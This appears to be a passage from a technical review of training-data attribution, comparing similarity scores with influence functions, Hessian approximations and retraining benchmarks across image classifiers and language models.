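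A correctly labelled example that harms one prediction can improve others, so the harm alone is not a reason to delete it. In the regression, deleting the point at (1, 2) reduces the error at (2, 1) from 0.485 to 0.421 but increases the error for a new test point at (1, 2) from 0.242 to 0.421. A model that has to handle both kinds of input is therefore more accurate on average if the example stays.

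## Cosine similarity, pixel distance and learned features as replacements

The input dot product favours long vectors, a defect unrelated to training. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance avoid this, and a neural network's learned features often capture what an image shows better than its pixels do. A better similarity score might therefore track influence more closely.

### Why long vectors win

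The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the test input is (1, 0). An identical training input has a dot product of 1 with it. The training input (2, 20) points in an almost perpendicular direction, with a cosine of only 0.1, but its dot product is 2. In general, a training vector b outranks a training vector a, even one that points in exactly the same direction as the test vector, whenever

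‖a‖ < ‖b‖ cos(b, x_test).

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so the identical input scores 1 and the other input scores 0.1. Euclidean distance also ranks the identical input first, at a distance of 0 compared with about 20 for the other.

Cosine similarity, pixel distance and comparisons of a network's activations cannot distinguish examples A and C from the earlier table, which have opposite labels but the same input, and therefore the same activations. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) splits influence functions, representer points and TracIn into a similarity term and terms for the training and test losses. A better similarity score improves only the similarity term. Adding the labels to the score is still not enough, because a training example can harm the prediction for a test example with the same label at any cosine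 below 1.

### Three tests of similarity scores

Hanawa and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these scores to find good similarity-based explanations, which show a user a training example as evidence for a prediction. They tested 14 scores on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs.

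- The model randomisation test compares the ranking from a trained model with the ranking from a model with random parameters. If the two are strongly correlated, the score hardly depends on what the model learned.
- The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicts for the test input.
- The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two groups and trains a model to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked example must then come from the same original class as the test input.

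Scores on raw inputs always fail the randomisation test because they give the same ranking for any model. Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer and all the gradient scores pass it. The table shows average success rates in the other two tests.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Input dot product | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Input distance | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Input cosine | 0.669 | 0.621 |
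| Last-layer dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |

On average, replacing the input dot product with the cosine doubles the success rate in the identical class test, but the results vary widely between datasets. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, the input dot product succeeded 69% of the time and the input cosine 94%. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs rarely line up pixel by pixel, the dot product succeeded 10% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten classes, and the cosine 29%. The cosine of last-layer features reached 78%.

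On the identical class test, influence functions did barely better on average than the input dot product. This would contradict most of the evidence from logistic regression if the test measured how well a score predicts the effect of retraining. The result is due partly to the lengths of the vectors and partly to how success is defined in the test.

### Long gradients and relative influence

The influence function is itself a dot product, but between transformed loss gradients rather than inputs. Multiplying each loss gradient by H^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the Hessian, gives vectors whose dot product is ∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) computes compact vectors with this property and uses them to group test examples that depend on similar training data.

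Long vectors can also dominate influence rankings. Hanawa and colleagues found that very long vectors were rare for CIFAR-10, yet influence functions and the gradient dot product selected only those. The same few images ranked highest for many test images, whatever their class. The angle between the vectors seemed to have a negligible effect.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. In an image of a digit, the input's length mostly reflects the amount of ink, so dividing by it removes a nuisance. The squared length of H^(−1/2)∇L(z), however, is the example's self-influence, so an example with a long vector has a strong effect on the model. Dividing by this length removes part of what leave-one-out retraining measures.

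Barshan and colleagues remove it deliberately. Their relative influence answers a modified question: which training example would change the test loss most if reweighting it could change the model only by a limited amount? Giving z extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(z). If they may move by at most δ, the largest permitted weight is

δ / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖.

An outlier that moves the parameters far can therefore have only a small weight. Multiplying this weight by the influence function gives the largest permitted change in the test loss, so this method ranks examples by influence divided by ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The version described earlier, which divides by the square root of self-influence, limits the expected squared change in the loss instead. For a single test example, it ranks training examples by the cosine between their H^(−1/2)∇L vectors and the test example's.

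This normalisation hides most of the difference in influence between examples D and E from the earlier comparison. Removing E changes the test loss about 160 times as much as removing D, but their cosines with the test example are similar in size, at 0.87 for D and −1.00 for E. The signs correctly mark D as helpful and E as harmful.

In return, relative influence produces much more specific lists. For the logistic regression on MNIST, its lists of the five most helpful images contained 30,431 different images, about six times as many as the influence function's lists. The model gave the labels of these images an average probability of 0.93, compared with 0.27 for the images the influence function selected. Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the language of a surname and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned Russian names that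 the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Jugai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov".

On MNIST, only 26–35% of the images that relative influence selected were also among the test image's nearest neighbours, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 the overlap was below 6%. When Barshan and colleagues deleted the top image selected by relative influence and retrained the logistic regression, the test loss rose by 0.0086 on average, compared with the earlier figures of 0.0106 for the influence function's choice and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The order of the three is uncertain, but deleting relative influence's choice appears to keep most of the effect on the chosen prediction while moving the parameters only a tenth as far as deleting the influence function's choice.

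Vector length explains some, but not all, of the failures in the identical class test. For a recurrent network that sorts questions by topic, switching from influence to relative influence raised the success rate from 29% to 99%. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the switch raised it only from 10% to 12%.

### Convincing a user and predicting a retrained model

The identical class test is based on the idea that people will suspect a mistake if a system justifies the label "cat" by showing a similar picture of a dog. Hanawa and colleagues cite psychological research in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it err, and they infer that illogical explanations could make users ignore even an accurate model. The test therefore measures plausibility, or how likely an explanation is to convince someone.

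None of the three tests retrains a model without the selected example. The influence function's poor results may partly reflect bad estimates, especially in neural networks. But even an exact leave-one-out ranking could fail the identical class test, because the example whose removal most harms a prediction may not have the predicted label.

The winning score shows how little the test requires of a model of retraining. In logistic regression, the gradient cosine splits into two factors:

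cos(r_test, r) · cos(x_test, x),

where r and r_test are the residuals, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, the cosine of the residuals is 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ. The gradient cosine is then the input cosine with a sign for label agreement. It contains neither the training-loss factor nor the Hessian.

If the inputs are never negative, this gradient cosine can't be positive for a training example with the other label. On Koh and Liang's 1s and 7s, it would pass the identical class test for almost every image while rating every harmful 7 as helpful. The gradient cosine contains more information with more classes or a deep network, and Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals alone did no better than chance in the subclass test. But a score can pass the identical class test and still get the sign of an example's influence wrong.

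Plausible explanations can be useful to someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction, who may want to see comparable cases and check that their labels make sense. Relative influence is meant for this user, although Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a large user study to establish how useful its lists are.

Someone who intends to change the training data needs to know the effect of retraining, so a mislabelled outlier is worth finding even if it would puzzle a user. A score that fails the identical class test may therefore be the right choice for this purpose and a poor one for explaining predictions to users. Convincing examples can also give false reassurance. A user who sees three correctly labelled cats next to a photograph of a cat learns that such pictures were in the training set, but not whether the prediction depends on them.

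A similar problem affects a test for language models by Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) in *Select or Project?*. They paraphrased 988 training examples and checked whether the gradient of each paraphrase was closer to that of its original than to those of other, similarly worded examples. They used the cosine because a large gradient could otherwise dominate the comparison. Using the full gradient of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the original was the closest match 99.3% of the time. When the model had written its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, the rate fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

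Hinterleitner and colleagues call this retrieval task a necessary condition for reliable influence rankings, reasoning that a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original. That is a good reason to expect similar gradient directions, but the original may still not have the most influence on the paraphrase. If the model already fits the original well, a different example with a high loss can have a larger effect.

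Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that can show the training passages most similar to any passage it generates. They do not claim to measure training influence, because the inverse Hessian is intractable at their scale, and they call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

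The method is indirect even as a measure of what the model itself treats as similar. The searchable index holds about 11 billion passages, represented by vectors from a separate embedding model. A small network translates Steerling's internal activations into that model's space before the search. Madsen and colleagues argue that retrieval reflects a model's own geometry by construction if the same encoder also feeds the prediction, but here the search and the prediction use different encoders. They report that when they searched for passages already in the index, the correct passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but it does not measure which passages shaped the output.

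### Learned features in image generators

Results from image generators suggest that learned features are useful for narrowing down the candidates but less reliable for identifying the most important one. *GUDA* (2026) studies which groups of training images matter to a generated image. As a baseline, it averages the similarity between the generated image and the images in each group, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This baseline was competitive on some measures of the overall ranking but usually weaker at identifying the top group.

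Visual similarity may also become less informative as datasets grow. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) compares generated images with those produced after a training source's contribution is removed. The sources whose removal changed an image most tended to resemble it when the training set was small, but resemblance was a poorer guide to the effect of removal when the set was large. The paper warns against treating resemblance as the ground truth for attribution.

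One can also train a similarity score to imitate influence. *Influcoder* (2026) first computes gradient-based scores for many pairs of texts, then trains an encoder so that the cosine between its vectors reproduces those scores. Searching with the result takes as little compute as searching with any other similarity score. However, the training targets are themselves cosine similarities between gradients, so even a perfect imitation would not measure leave-one-out influence.

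### The same fish in two models

Whether similarity tracks influence also depends on the model. Koh and Liang demonstrated this by training two classifiers to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares images by

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares training influence in two image classifiers. One is a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which equals 1 for identical images and falls rapidly towards 0 as the distance between their pixels grows, at a rate set by γ. The other is Inception v3 with all layers frozen except the top one, which makes it a logistic regression on the network's features. The paper computes the influence of every training image on a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly.

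In the support vector machine, influence fell with pixel distance, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful, as one would expect from a nearest-neighbour vote. In Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs whose representations in the model were very different from that of the test fish.

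Inception's two most helpful training images showed the distinctive appearance of clownfish, while the support vector machine's two matched the test image only superficially. Two models can therefore give the same correct answer but depend on different training images, even though the pixel distances are the same for both.

Without the Hessian, comparing Inception's features would not have found the helpful dogs either. These features are averages of activations that the network cuts off at zero, so they are never negative. As with the pixels of the 1s and 7s, this means that neither the dot product nor the cosine of the gradients can rate any dog as helpful for a fish. Koh and Liang describe only one test image in detail, so it is unclear how common such cases are. They also don't report retraining without the helpful dogs, but the model is a logistic regression on fixed features, the setting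 in which the influence function is best justified.

### When similarity is a fair proxy

Similarity works well in the support vector machine because the kernel makes the model local. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. A kernel model fits two training points exactly, one at 0.5 and one at −2, both with target 1, and the test point is at 0. For each training point, the table gives the kernel similarity to the test point and the exact fall in the test prediction when the model is fitted without that training point.

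| Kernel | Training point | Similarity | Fall in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, exp(−d²) | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Narrow, exp(−d²) | −2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Wide, exp(−d²/25) | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.184 |
| Wide, exp(−d²/25) | −2 | 0.852 | 0.046 |

With the narrow kernel, a training point's similarity to the test point almost equals its leave-one-out effect, because the training points barely interact and removing one leaves the other's contribution nearly unchanged. With the wide kernel, the points are almost equally similar to the test point, but removing the nearer one has four times the effect of removing the other. When one point is removed, the other can make up for much of its contribution, and similarity to the test point does not measure how much.

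Even in a local model, one needs the labels to tell whether a training example helps or harms a prediction. A nearby example may also have no influence, for instance if a support vector machine classifies it with a margin above 1. In a local model, similarity is therefore best used to rule out distant examples.

The distance at which a training example can still affect a prediction depends on how much of the data one removes. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data and estimates how much the presence of each training example contributes to a prediction. For a nearest-neighbour classifier in two dimensions, large subsets revealed only local relationships, while small subsets revealed more global ones, since a distant example may be the nearest one left when most of the data is missing.

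## Whether the comparison holds in deep networks

Most of the case against similarity scores comes from comparing them with the influence function. This is reasonable for logistic regression, where Koh and Liang's influence estimates closely matched the effect of deleting training images and refitting the model. Deep networks violate the influence function's assumptions, so if a similarity score disagrees with it there, either could be wrong.

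### Early retraining checks

Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST. They kept it to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it many times. It had not converged after 500,000 iterations, since another 500,000 reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss also curved downward in some directions, so they added a damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

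This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. To measure the actual change, Koh and Liang deleted an image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. Retraining from random parameters could have produced a quite different network. They also checked only images that the formula rated as influential, so the result doesn't show whether the formula missed other influential images.

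Their linear support vector machine tested a different assumption, that the loss has a second derivative. The influence function became accurate there only after they replaced the kink in the hinge loss with the smooth curve

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

where s is the margin and t controls how gradually the curve bends. The correlation of 0.95 with retraining was for t = 0.001, and it was still 0.91 at t = 0.1. They smoothed the loss only to compute influence and kept the original hinge loss for retraining. Koh and Liang point out that many neural networks contain a similar kink, in units called ReLUs that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Smoothing might therefore help there too, but this experiment used a linear model.

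### What goes wrong in a deep network

The main problems appear even in a network with two parameters. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output for the input 1 is w₁w₂. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of parameters whose product is 1 has zero loss, so there is no unique minimum. At (1, 1), raising one parameter slightly and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the output. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, so H has no inverse.

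If training stops early, at (0.5, 0.5), the output is only 0.25. The gradient is −0.375 for each parameter, so a further training step would raise both and improve the fit. But the loss curves downward in that direction, with an eigenvalue of −0.25. The influence function divides by this negative eigenvalue, which reverses the direction, so it predicts that extra weight on the example would lower both parameters and worsen the fit to that example. The gradient dot product predicts the correct direction, as does an influence function with damping greater than 0.25.

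Real networks have the same problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss often has flat or downward-curving directions and that people rarely train networks to convergence.

Random variation between training runs makes the formula hard to check. Suppose deleting an example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, but the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the example and one run without it would then be mostly noise. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

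### The fragility findings and the replies to them

In 2020, Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi reported that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the results, the estimates can disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and their quality depends on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of test example. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an influence function to judge a similarity score, because the influence estimate may be accurate for one test example and wrong for another, so a disagreement between the two doesn't always mean the similarity score is wrong.

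Researchers who replied dispute how much of the mismatch the formula causes. According to Hong and colleagues, Jacob Epifano and colleagues attributed part of it to how Basu's team designed the evaluation, and argued that regularisation alone does not solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced much of the apparent error to random initialisation and training order. They proposed predicting how the distribution of trained models shifts when the data change, which can be checked by averaging over many runs.

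Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a different kind of reply. They argue that a damped influence function in a deep network approximates the answer to another question, which does not involve retraining from scratch. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they minimise the loss. For each training example i, let Dᵢ(θ) measure how far the network's prediction has moved from its prediction at θˢ. With squared error, this is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The new objective is

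(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² + εL(z, θ).

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set, the second penalises changes to the parameters, and the third puts extra weight on z. When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this objective, because both penalties are zero there. This is true even if training never finished. Differentiating with respect to ε, as in the original derivation, then gives a parameter response of

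−(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It has the form

G = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Sᵢ Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Sᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has an additional part that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters. That part caused the negative eigenvalue in the two-parameter network. G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of the usual losses. At (0.5, 0.5), its eigenvalue in the direction that raises both parameters is 0.5, so the predicted movement is in the right direction.

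The response to this new objective is called the proximal Bregman response function because Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation and uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their activations, treats the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this objective.

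In logistic regression, the outputs are linear in the parameters, so G equals H. The new question and the old one therefore have the same answer at the minimum for small changes in weight, apart from the damping. In a deep network, the answers can differ because retraining can reach parameters that the two penalties would rule out.

This reply makes influence functions well defined in deep networks, but it also narrows what they can establish. A damped influence function estimates how the current network would respond to a little more weight on an example, with its other predictions held roughly in place, and it can still be used to judge a similarity score as a measure of that response. Finding out what a network trained without the example would do requires evidence from retraining.

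Someone who has only the finished network and can't repeat its training needs another standard. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) propose training the network a little further, with and without the example. In their slides for IBM Research, they treat the gradient dot product and influence functions as different approximations to this further training. If the original training had not converged, the parameters move even when the data stay the same, so they subtract that movement. They also average over the randomness of training.

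### Measuring attribution quality by retraining on subsets

Because measurements from single deletions are noisy, researchers now usually remove many examples at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, researchers retrain the network on random subsets of the training data and record each retrained network's loss on a test example. They also add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual losses, with signs chosen so that a good method has a positive score. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if the sums are unrelated to the losses.

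Removing many examples also reveals joint effects that leave-one-out misses. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel regression in which the fitted curve passes exactly through a training point. Deleting the point leaves the curve unchanged, so its leave-one-out influence on a nearby test point is zero, even though the point and its two neighbours together support the prediction there. A similarity score would rank the point highly, which seems sensible for identifying what supports the prediction but wrong for estimating the effect of removing that point alone.

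If all subsets are the same size, adding a constant to every example's score adds the same amount to every subset's sum, so the LDS doesn't change. But a large enough constant would make every harmful example appear helpful. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method ranks examples usefully, but not that it gives each one the right sign.

### How much the quality of the Hessian matters

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test whether a more accurate Hessian gives better attributions. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images from Digits, a set of handwritten digits only 8 pixels wide and 8 high. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each, or 5,000 networks in all. They then computed influence with the full Hessian and with four approximations, each simpler than the one before:

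- The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs.
- The block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between parameters in different layers.
- EK-FAC describes the directions of curvature within each layer using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then measures how strong the curvature is in each direction.
- K-FAC uses the same directions but estimates the strengths by multiplying those of the two small matrices, as if inputs and gradients were independent.

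The last two save a lot of memory. A layer with 64 inputs and 16 outputs has 1,024 weights, so its full block of the Gauss–Newton matrix has about a million entries, while the two small matrices have 4,352 in total. But K-FAC can't represent, for example, weights that are rarely active and also rarely receive large gradients.

More accurate approximations generally had higher scores. The full Hessian usually scored about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or better, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much each of the four steps contributed to the total drop in score from the full Hessian to K-FAC. Hong and colleagues measured an approximation's error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checking how far the result was from the original gradient.

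| Step | Share of error after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to block-diagonal | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

The −2% means that after 10 epochs, EK-FAC scored slightly higher than the more accurate block-diagonal version. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually added the most error, but the step that reduced LDS the most varied with training time and depth. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix added only 4% of the error but caused 72% of the lost LDS. The network still fitted its training data poorly then, and the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton leaves out is largest when the training errors are large.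 So that part contains useful information, even though it can cause problems by making eigenvalues negative. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the interactions between layers reduced LDS the most. In a network with one hidden layer trained for 100 epochs, the step to K-FAC caused the largest share of the lost LDS, at 46%.

These results suggest that curvature remains useful outside convex models, at least in small networks. They don't show how much one loses by leaving curvature out, because the comparison stops at K-FAC and omits the identity matrix, which gives the gradient dot product. The differences between the methods also shrank as training approached convergence, and every method did worse in deeper networks.

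### Gradient similarity against curvature on CIFAR-10

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do include the gradient dot product. Their own method avoids inverting the Hessian. It makes the trained parameters wander by taking training steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps them near their starting point. At each step it records the losses on the training and test examples. The influence of a training example is then

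−Cov(L(z, θ), L(z_test, θ)),

the negative covariance of the two losses over the parameters visited. If the losses rise and fall together, extra weight on the training example should lower the test loss.

This method uses the same information as the influence function. The parameters vary most in directions where the training loss is flattest. If the loss is roughly quadratic, their covariance matrix is the inverse of a damped Hessian, up to a scale factor. To first order, the covariance of the two losses is the product of their gradients with this matrix in between, which is the damped influence function. The method can also capture effects beyond this first-order approximation.

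Kreer and colleagues computed the LDS for ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, by retraining it on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment five times. Their Bayesian method and EK-FAC performed about equally well, though EK-FAC did slightly better on larger datasets and slightly worse on smaller ones. Both consistently beat the gradient dot product and TRAK, a method based on randomly compressed gradients. EK-FAC was also about five times as fast as the Bayesian method at this scale.

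This is the most direct evidence here that leaving out curvature makes attribution worse in a deep network. The methods were compared with retraining, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the influence function. Two methods that estimate curvature in very different ways reached similar scores, which makes the advantage less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. However, the experiment tested the gradient dot product, which already includes the labels and the training loss. It did not test dot products of raw inputs or activations, and it measured the effect of removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

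### The defence of the identity matrix

Sindlinger and colleagues write that replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient dot product, sounds naive but may be less poor than it seems. In support, they cite *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), by Nils Grünefeld, Jes Frellsen and Christian Hardmeier. That paper is about a model's uncertainty in its predictions, not which training examples affected them.

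Influence functions and uncertainty estimates share a formula. A standard estimate of the uncertainty in a prediction f is ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f, where the covariance matrix Σ describes how uncertain the parameters are. Σ is often chosen to be proportional to the inverse Hessian. An isotropic approach treats every direction alike, so Σ becomes a multiple of the identity matrix and the uncertainty is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The same simplification turns the influence function into the gradient dot product.

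But even if the identity matrix worked well for estimating uncertainty, that would be only weak evidence that it works for estimating influence. An uncertainty estimate multiplies a gradient by itself, so it is never negative, whether one uses the identity or the inverse Hessian. An influence estimate multiplies the gradients of two different examples, and its sign can change when the identity replaces the inverse Hessian. An approximation could therefore estimate uncertainty well and still confuse helpful training examples with harmful ones.

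In practice, a poor estimate of curvature may be worse than none. In the two-parameter network, the identity matrix gave the right direction and the undamped Hessian gave the wrong one. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Louis Jaburi and colleagues in which the identity matrix and EK-FAC often matched when fine-tuning language models. The gradient dot product may therefore be a reasonable choice when training is far from finished, when strong damping would remove most of the curvature anyway, or when one wants to know the effect of only a few more steps. This reasoning does not extend to the input dot product, which omits the labels and the training loss as well as the curvature.

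### A network in which the yardstick fails

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of rankings on a small convolutional network, and the results show that the influence function can be a misleading standard. They trained the network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs and ranked 500 training images for each of 500 test images, with three random seeds. The ranking from one gradient step was almost unrelated to the ranking from the damped inverse Hessian (τ = 0.058), much as in their logistic regression on FashionMNIST. The two methods agreed on the sign of the influence for 53% of the images.

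In the logistic regression, reweighting an image and removing it gave similar rankings, so one could attribute poor predictions of a refit's effect to the gradient step. With an extra weight of 0.001, the τ between the two rankings was 0.914, but in the convolutional network it was −0.052. Increasing the extra weight to 0.1 raised the network's τ only to 0.060. Li and colleagues computed both effects by optimising further from the trained parameters, so this mismatch does not come from an error in the Hessian.

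With the smaller weight, upweighting and removal agreed on whether an image was helpful for only 5% of the images, far below the 50% expected by chance. Unfinished training could explain this. Suppose further optimisation lowers the test loss by 0.01 whatever happens to the image, while the image itself changes the loss by only 0.0001. The loss would then fall after either change, making the image look helpful when upweighted and harmful when removed, so the two tests would disagree about nearly every image.

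Koh and Liang anticipated part of this problem. They showed that near a minimum, the influence function's estimate of the parameter change differs from the result of one further optimisation step by the same constant for every training example. Subtracting the effect of further training alone, as Wei and colleagues do, should remove this constant. It would not correct the order of the images, which may have differed because the effects of single images were small compared with differences in where the optimiser stopped.

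For this network, the τ of 0.058 shows that the gradient dot product and the influence function disagree, but not which is closer to leave-one-out retraining. Any similarity score that disagrees with the influence function here would have to be compared with retraining to show that it fails. Li and colleagues made this comparison for representation similarity in a removal test on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Retraining without the images that this score ranked as most harmful lowered test accuracy instead of raising it.

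## Similarity and influence in language models

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, so a training text supplies both the inputs and the labels. Texts with similar wording therefore tend to share some labels. Unlike a dot product of pixels, a similarity score for text can reflect whether a training text has the same labels as the test text. But it does not measure how well the model already predicts those labels or how firmly the other training texts constrain the parameters.

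### Ways to compare two texts

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, treats each text as a bag of words. For a query q and a training text d, one common form of the score is

Σₜ wₜ · fₜ / (fₜ + k(1 − b + b·ℓ/ℓ̄)),

where t runs over the words of the query. The count fₜ is how often word t occurs in d, the weight wₜ is larger for rarer words, ℓ/ℓ̄ is the length of d relative to the average text, and k and b are constants that the user sets. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in a long text count for less. Word order has no effect. For the query "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the sentence "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" scores almost as high as an exact copy.

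Embedding similarity uses a separate network to turn each text into a vector, then compares the vectors with a dot product or cosine similarity. It can match paraphrases that share few words. Like BM25, it doesn't use the model whose output one wants to explain. Hidden-state similarity compares that model's own activations, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

### Different lists with similar effects

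Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rankings of training examples by the similarity of the network's final features correlated only modestly with rankings by gradients. Yet both kinds of ranking were useful in a test where, for each of 50 test examples, they removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell.

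On the sentiment task, removing the 500 nearest neighbours lowered the probability by 0.540 on average, compared with 0.526 for the 500 examples ranked highest by the influence function and 0.021 for 500 random examples. On the inference task, removing 50 examples chosen by similarity lowered it by 0.106, compared with 0.068 for the best gradient method. When 500 examples were removed, choosing them by gradients had the larger effect (0.446, against 0.306 for similarity).

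Two quite different lists can pass this test because removing any large group of examples that supports the predicted class produces a good score. A classifier's final features tend to place examples of one class close together, so the nearest neighbours probably form such a group. The test does not check whether a method ranks single examples correctly or finds those that harm a prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. They were interested in similarity because it is fast to compute. It took under 0.0001 seconds per test example, while influence for the top five layers of BERT took about five minutes.

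### Twelve methods on the same texts

In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth published a much broader comparison, covering 12 methods in four groups.

| Source of the score | Methods |
|---|---|
| Loss gradients | Raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for the Adam optimiser, adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Internal states | Last token's final-layer activations, average final-layer activations, attention patterns |
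| Separate embedding models | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, llama-embed-nemotron-8b |
| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

They fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random training texts.

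Rank correlation between the gradient methods and the embedding methods was negligible, and considerably lower than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found with BERT. The pattern was similar across models and datasets, so the disagreement is not specific to one architecture.

Schoenegger and Roth read 60 pairs of nearest-neighbour lists. BM25 often matched texts because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings more often grouped texts by the kind of response they called for, even across unrelated topics. Some of the lists from these three methods put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

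Embedding similarity has a low correlation with the gradient score, so it is a poor substitute for it. The correlation alone, without retraining the model, does not show which of the two is closer to training influence.

### Predictable pairs in uncorrelated rankings

Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible rank correlation between plain gradient scores and Hessian-adjusted ones, but also a seemingly contradictory result, that one method's scores were good at predicting which of two training texts the other would rank higher. For each test text, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training texts and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of them, using only the difference between the two texts' scores under the predicting method as input. They then measured the regression's accuracy on the remaining pairs.

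They suggest that the Hessian changes the scores systematically but preserves information about which text in a pair matters more. This can't be the whole explanation, because for a single test text the two measures are almost the same thing. A regression with one input and no intercept can only copy the first method's order or reverse it. If the methods order a share p of the pairs the same way, Kendall's τ is 2p − 1. Choosing the better of copying and reversing gives an accuracy of

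(1 + |τ|)/2,

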